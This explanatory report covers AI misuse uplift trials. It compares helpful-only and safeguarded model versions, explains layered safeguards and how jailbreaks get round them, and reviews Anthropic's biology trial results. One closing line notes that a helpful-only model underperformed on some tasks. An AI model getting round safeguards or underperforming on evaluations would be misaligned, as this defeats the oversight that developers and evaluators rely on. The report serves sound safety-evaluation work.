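# Helpful-only or safeguarded: which version of a model to give participants in AI misuse uplift trials

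## What is a misuse uplift trial, and which versions of a model can participants be given?

A misuse uplift trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task linked to causing harm. Researchers give one group a model and another only the internet, set both the same problem and compare the scores. Many published trials concern biology, particularly whether a chatbot could help someone without specialist training obtain a dangerous virus. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity of interest as the marginal increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

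Developers also test models without a human user, on question sets called benchmarks, but a benchmark score poorly predicts what a person can do with the model's help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave models with excellent benchmark scores to novices in a real laboratory and found no significant rise in the share who completed the work.

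The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI safety institute uses it only for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. Misuse trials study uplift in the narrower sense.

### The parts of a trial

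Researchers can't recruit actual terrorists, so they recruit stand-ins. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and heard that the students and professionals who take part differ systematically from real attackers in their motives and constraints. The usual stand-in is a novice with some scientific education, because many developers' risk thresholds concern people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. Hong and colleagues recruited even less experienced people, admitting only those with at most two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant laboratory techniques.

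The researchers then assign participants at random, so that the groups differ only by chance, apart from their access to the model. The AI arm gets the model, usually with the internet as well, and the control arm gets the internet or other existing tools. In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. To keep AI away from the control arm, Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on participants' devices and on the network, but four control participants still reported occasional use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, lists two other ways AI can reach the control arm, through AI-written material on ordinary web pages and through participants who consult a chatbot after hours. Such exposure tends to raise the control score and make the model look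 less useful than it is.

The task can be written work or laboratory work. In a trial reported in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues had participants spend eight weeks on laboratory procedures that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Both are proxy tasks, which are harmless or less harmful substitutes for the dangerous task. Success on a proxy does not guarantee success on the dangerous task, and Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone relies on it.

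Experts grade the results against a rubric, a list of the points a good answer must contain. The consultancy Deloitte did this for Anthropic, scoring the key steps of each plan. The trial also recorded critical failures, which are errors that would by themselves make a plan fail. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, but graders need not know which participants had one. In the laboratory trial, staff received samples from both arms mixed together.

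The headline number is usually the uplift ratio:

uplift ratio = mean score of the AI arm ÷ mean score of the control arm

In Anthropic's trial, the control arm averaged 25%, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported ratios of 1.70 and 2.53, presumably from unrounded scores. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. In the laboratory trial, four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm completed the core sequence, for a ratio of 0.79. Because so few people finished, the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

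The ratio is simple but easy to misread, because it depends heavily on the control arm's score. When the control arm averages 25% on a rubric that stops at 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 4. With an average of 10%, the limit would be 10. If the control arm scores zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating that case as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked altogether. A high ratio also doesn't mean that anyone's plan would have worked. In Anthropic's trial, every participant made at least one critical failure, with or without the model.

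### What stands between a trained model and the public

As Paskov and colleagues point out, participants usually get a model inside a larger system of instructions, safety filters and tools, and the organisers have to decide how much of that system to leave in place. Anthropic's system is a useful example because the company has described its layers at some length.

The innermost layer is refusal training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. A participant who asks such a model a dangerous question will usually be refused. In Anthropic's tests with clearly prohibited requests on many topics, Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time. Refusal training is weaker than that figure suggests, because it can fail against a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to answer what it is meant to refuse.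 Anthropic acknowledged in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that widely known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most models of the time, unless those models had a further defence.

The next layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat website's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, and it reported the same of Claude Opus 5. Software that connects to a model directly does not include those instructions unless someone adds them, so a research team that builds its own chat window for participants may omit this layer unintentionally.

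Classifiers are separate models that read prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones, whether or not the main model would refuse. When Anthropic switched on its new safeguards and reran the biology questions that had drawn harmful answers from Claude Opus 4, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. In another pre-release test, Anthropic ran its classifiers on the material from an internal biology trial. They blocked either the prompt or the answer in 100% of cases, so a participant who asked the same questions with the classifiers on would have been blocked every time. The rate was 72.3% for a published virology test that leaves out the most hazardous questions.

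Safeguards can block a model from answering without showing the participant a refusal. On Claude Fable 5, a biology question can cause the system to switch to a less capable model, which then answers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August 2026 cut these switches by about 85%, with much of the benefit going to everyday health and educational questions. Switching complicates a trial because the participant still receives an answer, and the final score mixes the work of two models.

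Monitoring works more slowly. More powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards for jailbreaks and other misuse, and staff decide whether to act against an account. This doesn't affect the model's response to a participant's first dangerous question. Monitoring may never matter in a two-day trial, but in an eight-week trial a participant could lose their account halfway through.

Finally, Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations with a legitimate need, such as life-science laboratories, from certain classifiers. Those classifiers would not block a participant using an exempt account, but the model would still have refusal training.

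### How developers make a helpful-only model

A helpful-only model is a version that answers harmful requests because it was never trained to refuse them or had that training removed. The developer can take a model that has learned from text and train it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. Or the developer can start with a model that already refuses and train it on examples of complying with requests it would have refused. Anthropic's 2025 definition, models "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed", covers both methods.

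Both routes change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour. A helpful-only model is therefore similar to the public one but not identical, and it is sometimes older. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's human testers generally used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot (a copy of the model saved at one point in its training), which still occasionally refused requests.

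Switching off the classifiers leaves the model itself unchanged, so it still refuses requests as it was trained to. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Fable is the public version, and Mythos is the version with relaxed safeguards for vetted customers. Mythos still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot for its biological red teaming and uplift trials because refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores.

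Descriptions of these versions can be imprecise. In one passage of the same document, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", which is true of the outer layers at most. Hong and colleagues write more precisely that their models "did not have safety classifiers enabled", but this does not mean that the models were helpful-only.

### The versions in order

To see how the versions differ, suppose a developer considers sourdough bread a grave threat to the public and has built safeguards to stop its model from helping people make it. A participant who has never baked asks for full instructions for growing a starter and producing a loaf within ten days.

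1. A helpful-only model gives the whole recipe, with quantities, temperatures and times, and goes on to answer questions about why the starter smells of paint thinner.
2. A refusal-trained model without classifiers declines. It may explain in general terms what fermentation is. Its refusals are not perfectly consistent, so over several days a persistent participant may still collect some useful pieces.
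3. The full public product declines too, and if the model does begin to answer, a classifier cuts it off or the system passes the question to a weaker model that knows less about bread. Repeated attempts may draw the attention of the monitoring staff.
4. The public product plus a supplied jailbreak produces a recipe, though perhaps a worse one. The oven temperature may be missing. Anthropic found that jailbroken answers usually contained less detail than those of a helpful-only model.
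5. A model further trained for the dangerous task, in this case on baking, answers as freely as the helpful-only model and might also notice that the participant has bought the wrong flour.

The first three versions differ in how many of its own safeguards the developer leaves in place. The fourth adds a working jailbreak, and the fifth adds the skill and computing power to retrain a model, either of which an attacker might bring. The list is not ordered from most to least uplift. The fifth version could well provide more uplift than the first, and the fourth could provide almost any amount between the third and the first, depending on the jailbreak.

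### Why there is a choice at all

Developers run many of these trials before release, when the safeguards may be unfinished, and sometimes use the results to help decide whether to deploy those safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers against biological misuse and Claude Sonnet 4 without them, based partly on the trial result for Opus 4. A trial that assumed the classifiers were already in place could not have informed that choice. At this stage, a developer wants a pre-mitigation estimate, meaning an estimate of the risk the model would pose without its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company lets trusted parties use the unsafeguarded version so that it can measure the most that the technology can do.

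Outside researchers rarely have that option. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave their participants commercial models from several developers. Hong and colleagues, however, had models without classifiers in a trial partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic also lets some external evaluators test its models with refusal training, without it, or both. Other outside researchers use commercially available models, which can change during a study. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had designed a cybersecurity experiment around a public model that began refusing far more often after an update. The team could no longer access the earlier version.

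## What does each version let a trial estimate?

Suppose the developer that fears sourdough runs a trial with three groups instead of two. Everyone has the internet and two days to write a plan for producing a loaf. One group has nothing else, another also has a helpful-only model, and the last has the safeguarded model that the public gets. Graders score every plan from 0 to 1 without knowing which group it came from. Call the mean scores C for the internet-only control arm, H for the helpful-only arm and S for the safeguarded arm. Each model then has its own uplift, which can be a difference or a ratio:

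pre-mitigation uplift = H − C, or H ÷ C

post-mitigation uplift = S − C, or S ÷ C

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and is at least roughly as capable as the public version on uncontroversial topics. Despite the name, such a model does not have to exist before the public one, because a developer may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time.

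The same three scores also give the share of the uplift that the safeguards remove:

share removed = (H − S) ÷ (H − C)

If, to use invented numbers, C is 0.25, H is 0.60 and S is 0.30, the helpful-only model adds 35 percentage points to the mean score, for a ratio of 2.4. The safeguarded model adds 5 points, for a ratio of 1.2. The safeguards therefore remove 30 of the 35 points, or about 86% of the uplift. Because a ratio of 1 means no uplift, comparing the ratios requires subtracting 1 from each. This gives 1.4 and 0.2, which is again a reduction of about 86%. Comparing 2.4 with 1.2 directly would wrongly suggest that the safeguards only halved the uplift.

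The share removed is the least precise of these estimates because it divides one measured difference by another. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, the mean of a ten-person group has a standard error of nearly 5 points. If H were 5 points lower and S 5 points higher, the share would fall to 67%, and with both shifts reversed it would rise to 100%. If the helpful-only arm does no better than the control arm, the denominator is zero and the share is undefined. A trial that finds no uplift without safeguards therefore cannot show how much uplift the safeguards would remove from a more capable model.

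S can even fall below C. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a case in which users would spend more time jailbreaking the model than its answers would save them. In the sourdough trial, a participant who spends two days trying to get a chatbot to answer has no time left to look up a recipe. The share removed would then exceed 100%. A real attacker, however, would presumably notice the problem and go back to the search engine.

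### When some users get past the safeguards

S describes the people in the trial. Outside it, some malicious users may find a jailbreak good enough to give them everything the helpful-only model would. Let f be the fraction of malicious users who reach that level, and assume that the others stay at S:

average score = (1 − f) × S + f × H

If a tenth of them get through, the average is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.33, and the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.32. Each further tenth adds 0.12 to the ratio.

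| Fraction reaching the unsafeguarded level | Average score | Uplift ratio | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 86% |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.50 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0% |

This works only if S is the mean score of participants who did not bypass the safeguards. If S also includes participants in the safeguarded arm who found a working jailbreak, adding a fraction f counts them twice.

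The average also doesn't show who benefits. A ratio of 1.32 could mean that every malicious user improved slightly, from 0.25 to 0.33, or that nine-tenths of them barely improved while the remaining tenth more than doubled their score to 0.60. If a plan has to score at least 0.5 to produce edible bread, nobody succeeds in the first case, but a tenth of users do in the second.

The number of steps in the task matters too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's classifiers, includes a simple model of a process in which every step must succeed. A user has a 95% chance of completing a step if the answer is as detailed as a helpful-only model's, 50% if it has half the detail, and 5% otherwise. The safeguarded case is based on the best red teamer (a tester who tries to defeat the safeguards) and assumes a 60% chance of full detail and a 40% chance of half, which gives the user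 a 77% chance of completing each step.

The safeguarded model's 77% chance of success on a single step is not much worse than the helpful-only model's 95%. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing is about 60% with the helpful-only model and 7% with the safeguarded one. Over fifty steps, the chances are about 8% and roughly two in a million. The paper puts the fifty-step reduction at five orders of magnitude and stresses that the mathematical model is only an illustration.

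The fifty-step result relies heavily on treating the steps as independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of users have a jailbreak that works every time. Those users finish fifty steps 8% of the time, so the success rate across all users is at least 0.8%. The safeguards then reduce success by at most a factor of ten, instead of tens of thousands. The success rate on a long task therefore depends greatly on whether many participants occasionally get a full answer or a few always do, and a mean score does not distinguish the two.

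### Why the safeguarded score is not a fixed property of the model

Two competent teams could test the same safeguarded model and get very different values of S, partly because their participants differ. Someone who gives up at the first refusal will score close to C, while someone who rephrases the question forty times may score higher. Vaccaro and colleagues list familiarity with the model and repeated interaction among the conditions most likely to increase harmful uplift, and recommend that researchers specify them in advance. Skill at asking questions also affects H, but persistence matters less because a helpful-only model rarely refuses.

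The length of the trial matters for a similar reason. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assumes that novices would make the same requests of a safeguarded model as of an unsafeguarded one, in the same order, but would spend longer on each. If so, a two-day trial might find S close to C because participants ran out of time, while a two-month trial of the same model might find S close to H.

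Other models can also change the result. If a participant's first model refuses a question and a second answers it, S reflects both models. Zhang and colleagues' participants had models from several developers, so a participant refused by one could try another. Other models complicate C too, since an attacker without the tested model may still have another chatbot. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with this by defining dangerous biological help relative to the tools available in 2021, before chatbots of this kind were in general use. OpenAI considers the risk from other developers' models separately, when it decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

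S also depends on when the trial is run, because developers retrain classifiers and adjust what they block, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, while users find new jailbreaks. Bowen and colleagues conclude that a post-mitigation evaluation gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker might cause, because nobody can identify every future jailbreak in advance. That is true of attack methods, but a developer can also strengthen its safeguards after the test, which would lower S.

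A value of S therefore means little without a description of the conditions under which it was measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, whose reporting rules cover benchmarks, asks developers to state which safeguards were active and how much effort testers put into getting around them, for instance in hours. The same details would make S much easier to interpret in a trial with human participants.

### The comparison with drug trials

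Drug trials have a related problem. Researchers prescribe a pill to half of the patients, and some of them don't take it. Comparing everyone who was prescribed the drug with everyone who wasn't gives the effect of being offered it, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. If the drug works, the effect of taking it is usually larger.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* separates the effect of being assigned access to a model from the effect on people who used it. It recommends treating the effect of assignment as the main result and checking it against the effect on people who used the model as assigned.

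S − C is roughly comparable to the effect of offering dangerous help, and H − C to the effect of receiving it. If the comparison were exact, (S − C) ÷ (H − C) would be the fraction of participants who got through the safeguards. In the sourdough trial, that would be 0.05 ÷ 0.35, or about one in seven.

But the comparison isn't exact, and the figure of one in seven could be badly wrong. An untaken pill has no effect, whereas a model that refuses to describe a starter can still draw up a timetable, explain what gluten is and correct the participant's spelling. All 5 points of uplift could come from this sort of help, without anyone getting a forbidden answer. Refusals can also waste participants' time, which lowers S. And many answers are partial doses, because a jailbroken model may leave out details or a weaker model may take over.

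The reasons for missing the treatment also differ. A patient usually chooses not to take a pill, whereas a participant in a misuse trial wants the answer and the developer withholds it. Participants who get past the safeguards are likely to be unusually skilled or determined, and may make better use of the answers than the average participant or need them less.

Unlike remembering to take a pill, jailbreaking can also spread from one user to many. If one user publishes a jailbreak, the fraction of users who get past the safeguards can rise overnight, so the rate in a trial is a poor guide to the rate a month later. A helpful-only model also has somewhat different weights from the public one, so H − C measures the effect of a slightly different intervention.

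The drug-trial distinction applies more directly within a single arm. Participants given a helpful-only model may barely use it because they distrust it or find a search engine more familiar. H is then the effect of offering the model, and it understates the model's effect on people who use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests that researchers log usage and define compliance beforehand, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks.

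### Which decision each estimate informs

Pre-mitigation uplift helps determine whether a model needs safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI judges capability with a version of the model that almost never refuses test questions on safety grounds. A model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it can give meaningful help that would enable a novice with a basic technical background to create a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it releases the model. This decision requires the scores H and C, and a judgement about what level of H is dangerous.

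Whether the safeguards suffice is a separate decision, for which the relevant estimate is post-mitigation uplift. OpenAI prepares a second report for this decision on how a user could still cause the harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. An internal advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. A trial can estimate S, but the group would also need an estimate of f, the fraction of malicious users who get through. These rules date from April 2025 and may not last. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was rewriting its safety rules.

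The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, asks developers to compare a model's risk with safeguards in place against its risk at full capability. It also asks them to consider how likely their safeguards are to become more or less effective. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can choose another way of complying with the EU's AI Act.

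Bowen and colleagues describe what a developer might do with each combination of results. They use refusals as the post-mitigation measure, but a trial could use S − C instead.

| | The public version reliably refuses | The public version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability without safeguards** | Online access and publication of the weights are both likely to be safe | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
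| **Dangerous capability without safeguards** | Restricted online access may be safe, but the weights must stay private and secure | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

The weights matter because most safeguards are not part of them. Classifiers, monitoring and account rules run on the developer's computers, so they do not apply to someone running their own copy of the model. Refusal training is part of the weights, but that person can train it away. S is then largely irrelevant, and H is the better guide, or a value above H if the person also trains the model for the dangerous task. For this reason, OpenAI gives further training as an example of what its tests should include when it plans to publish a model's weights.

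The main difference between publication and theft is that publication gives everyone the model, while theft may give it to a single group, which could then pass it on. Under the European Commission code, developers specify which thieves their security should stop. One type it describes is roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. The code waives the security requirements for a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because a thief could download the better one.

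## Which version did Anthropic's biological trials use?

Since May 2025, Anthropic has usually given participants in its biological uplift trials a helpful-only model. It stated in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (the document describing the models and their testing) that it uses a helpful-only model "when available" to avoid refusals. The trials therefore estimate pre-mitigation uplift. None of the trials below had a separate arm with the public version, but Anthropic compared versions in two other trials, one of Claude 3 and one with a supplied jailbreak.

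It can be hard to find out which version participants used. Anthropic often refers to the model in a trial by its ordinary name, and explains only in a general passage on methods that participants had a helpful-only version. For some trials it doesn't specify the version, and for one model it gives two conflicting answers.

| Model | Task | Version participants used |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Weapon acquisition plan; virus protocol | Not named in the later system cards that give the ratios |
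| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Weapon acquisition plan | "Safeguards removed"; for Sonnet 4, an earlier snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4 | Virus protocol | Not named with the result |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Virus protocol | Helpful-only, earlier snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Virus protocol; new biological methods | Helpful-only, earlier snapshot |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Virus protocol; catastrophic scenario | Helpful-only, earlier snapshot |
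| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Catastrophic scenario | Helpful-only, earlier snapshot |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Crop disease exercise | Final version |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Crop disease exercise | Conflicting descriptions |

Anthropic used earlier snapshots in these trials because a trial with people takes much longer than an automated test. It can run an automated test on many snapshots, including the final one, and report the highest score, but trial participants get one helpful-only version made from a snapshot that already exists. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared automated test scores and concluded that the earlier snapshot performed as well as the released model. Such a snapshot may still understate how much the finished model would help a participant.

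### Plans for acquiring a weapon

The 2025 trial of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 informed a decision under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks. At the time, the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needed Level 3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a biological weapon or another weapon of mass destruction.

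Anthropic recruited the participants through two outside companies, SepalAI and Mercor. Those in the AI arm used Anthropic's ordinary chat website, with a research tool and a mode that lets the model reason for longer before it answers. Participants could use any software they liked, but Anthropic gave them no hints about how to use it. Given the policy on helpful-only models, "safeguards removed" almost certainly means that the model had neither classifiers nor refusal training, though the phrase could refer to the classifiers alone.

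Anthropic had decided that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a gain of at least 80 percentage points, would mean significant additional risk. The ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, both in the acceptable range.

The control arm averaged 25%, so a model could at most quadruple the average score, a gain of 75 percentage points. Even that would not have crossed the upper limit, so the trial could show that a model was acceptable but not that it had exceeded the limit.

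Anthropic nevertheless released Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards, partly because the result was so close to the lower limit. The control arm averaged 25%, so a ratio of 2.8 would have required an average of 70% in the AI arm. The Opus 4 arm had at most ten participants, who averaged 63%, with a reported spread of 13 points either way. Whether that spread is a standard deviation or a confidence interval, the data are compatible with a true average of 70%. The control arm was just as small, and if it had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86.

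The other evidence was mixed. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte questioned the model for three days and found substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two automated tests of acquiring a pathogen, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of Level 3 capability. But it beat the experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the threshold of 27.

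Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the Level 3 threshold, and described the safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". It treated the 2.8 limit as approximate, although a literal reading favoured lighter safeguards. This caution was reasonable given the size of the groups.

Sonnet 4 kept the lighter Level 2 safeguards, on somewhat weaker evidence. Participants in its trial had used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final model, and the company called the results initial. An underestimate would matter more here than for Opus 4, because the low ratio helped to justify the lighter safeguards. However, Sonnet 4's participants averaged 42%, and they would have had to score 28 percentage points higher with the final model to reach the limit. Deloitte's specialists also found Sonnet 4 about as helpful as its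 predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

In its previous round of testing, Anthropic had run the same trial on Sonnet 3.7, which it released under Level 2. When Deloitte rescored that trial with its updated rubric, the ratio was 1.53. The account of the rescored result shows a trend across models, but for Sonnet 3.7 it omits which version participants used, the size of the groups and the scores behind the ratio.

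### Protocols for making a virus

By late 2025 Anthropic was applying Level 3 safeguards to its strongest models, and attention moved to the Level 4 threshold, which Anthropic defined as substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. To match this threshold, Anthropic recruited PhD-level biologists instead of people standing in for novices, and asked them to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a hard-to-make virus.

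Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric. Anthropic later explained that the rubric has 96 points and 18 places where a protocol can fail critically. Participants got 16 hours of working time, spread over three or four days in the later trials.

The results for five models are below. Dashes mark values that Anthropic's written descriptions leave out.

| Model | People in AI arm | Days allowed | Mean score | Mean critical failures (of 18) | Uplift ratio |
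|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | – | 0.403 | 9.57 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 2 | 0.498 | 8.36 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.668 | 5.8 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | – | 4.3 | – |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered in advance that an uplift ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the AI arm, would count as an important signal of increasing capability. The ratio was 1.97 and the average was 5.8, so the model met neither threshold.

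It narrowly missed the first threshold. The AI arm's mean score of 0.668 was 1.97 times the control arm's, which implies a control mean of about 0.34. Doubling that would have required a score of 0.678, one percentage point higher than the AI arm's. With ten people in one group and eleven in the other, chance could easily account for a difference that small. The failure count was further from its limit.

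The trials' different lengths complicate comparisons between models. Opus 4's participants had two days and Opus 4.5's had four, and the extra time also helped people without a model. The implied control average rises from about 0.27 to 0.34. Anthropic therefore rightly compared each AI arm with its own control arm, but the size of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 still depends on the measure. The ratio of the AI arm's average to the control arm's rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, while the difference between them rose from 22 percentage points to 33.

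Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not need Level 4 safeguards because, although the model had been meaningfully more helpful than its predecessors, the protocols still contained errors that would have stopped them from working. The company admitted that this conclusion was less clear than it would have liked, partly because it knew little about how state weapons programmes operate, since secrecy rules limit what a private company can learn about them.

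Three months later, Anthropic ran the trial again with Opus 4.6, and the scores fell. Participants averaged a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures, although Opus 4.6 was the stronger model on most other biology tests. They had one day less than the Opus 4.5 group, which may explain some of the difference. The small group size probably explains some of it too, because a trial with ten people can rank a newer model below an older one for reasons unrelated to either model.

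The published scores for Opus 4.5 also changed. The Opus 4.6 system card lists them as 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures, and the description of the trial doesn't explain the change. If the control average stayed the same, a score of 0.61 would lower the uplift ratio to about 1.8. If Deloitte or Anthropic also rescored the control arm, the ratio could be higher or lower than 1.8.

### A threshold that moved

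Anthropic also changed the threshold, which now required the AI arm to average fewer than 1.8 critical failures, down from 4.5. The revised version does not include the alternative test, a ratio above 2.

A good argument for the stricter limit is that if a single critical failure ruins a protocol, a group that averages four has not produced much that works. Anthropic said it had consulted experts and that the new limit better represented the obstacles someone would meet in a laboratory. When it published the Opus 4.5 result, it had also warned that the old thresholds were highly conservative and might change.

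The timing of the change raises some concern, because Opus 4.5 had just come within a point of the old threshold when the next system card introduced a different one. The description of the trial gives no date for the change, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic made it before or after seeing the new results. The verdict on Opus 4.6 would have been the same under either threshold, because its 6.6 failures met neither.

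The change in threshold did affect how Claude Mythos Preview's result was classified. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that participants with this model averaged 4.3 critical failures. That would have been an important signal of increasing capability under the threshold registered for Opus 4.5, but it didn't count as one under the new threshold because it was more than twice the limit.

Both readings are defensible because the two thresholds measure different things. The old one was a warning that models were improving, which they were. The new one is closer to a test of whether the protocols would work. They would not, since even the best protocols from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups each contained two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four.

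Anthropic also had the helpful-only Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, with a wider set of tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols biologists wrote with the model. Five attempts are too few to rank the two approaches, but they suggest that the biologists, who had no background in weapons or biodefence, added little to what the model could write alone.

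Anthropic compared both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with a single control arm of just six people, who had only the internet. It describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than the control arm's, but its written account gives no uplift ratio. The account focuses on the number of critical failures in the AI arm, which can be interpreted without a control arm.

### Trials of new ideas

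The virus protocol trial concerns a virus whose reconstruction is already described in the scientific literature. Anthropic designed other trials to study whether a model could help someone develop a weapon that does not yet exist.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic split twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology into an AI arm and an internet-only control arm. Participants had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological methods. Independent graders, some of them former government staff, scored the reports. The result would count as serious only if the AI arm did significantly better than the control arm and at least some participants succeeded completely.

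The AI arm scored about twice as high, but nobody succeeded completely, and the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to work. Opus 4.6 was not statistically significantly better than Opus 4.5. A ratio of 2 had been one of the warning signs in the virus protocol trial a few months earlier, but in this trial it was not enough without at least one fully successful plan.

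These trials mattered more than the earlier ones because Opus 4.6 had reached the limits of most of the automated biology tests, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on trials and expert testers when it decided that the model didn't need Level 4 safeguards, and it warned that the margin was narrowing.

Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists the helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, with web search, and asked them to produce a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent within 16 hours. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no internet-only group, so there is no control score to calculate uplift from. Graders instead judged whether any plan was both substantially improved by the model and realistic enough to carry out.

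No plan met that standard. Even the best had technical gaps that specialists could spot, and the graders found the results similar to those from earlier models. They also noticed that the model sometimes built on a participant's unworkable idea without objecting. This kind of trial can reveal a plan that is alarming in itself, but it can't show how much worse the same biologists would have done with a search engine.

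By this time, Anthropic had rewritten its policy to assess models against two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, instead of assigning each model a safety level. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers the development of new ones. Anthropic applied classifiers for CB-1 and concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2.

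Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, not because of the biological trials. The company judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release.

### Mythos 5 and the case of the well-resourced attacker

In June 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model yet in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. It released both with a warning that it thought "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

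Anthropic repeated the scenario trial with five teams instead of individuals. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps. All five chose the same general class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps when tested.

The teams used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. This time, Anthropic had not directly compared this version with the final model, and said only that it expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities. The helpful-only version considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions.

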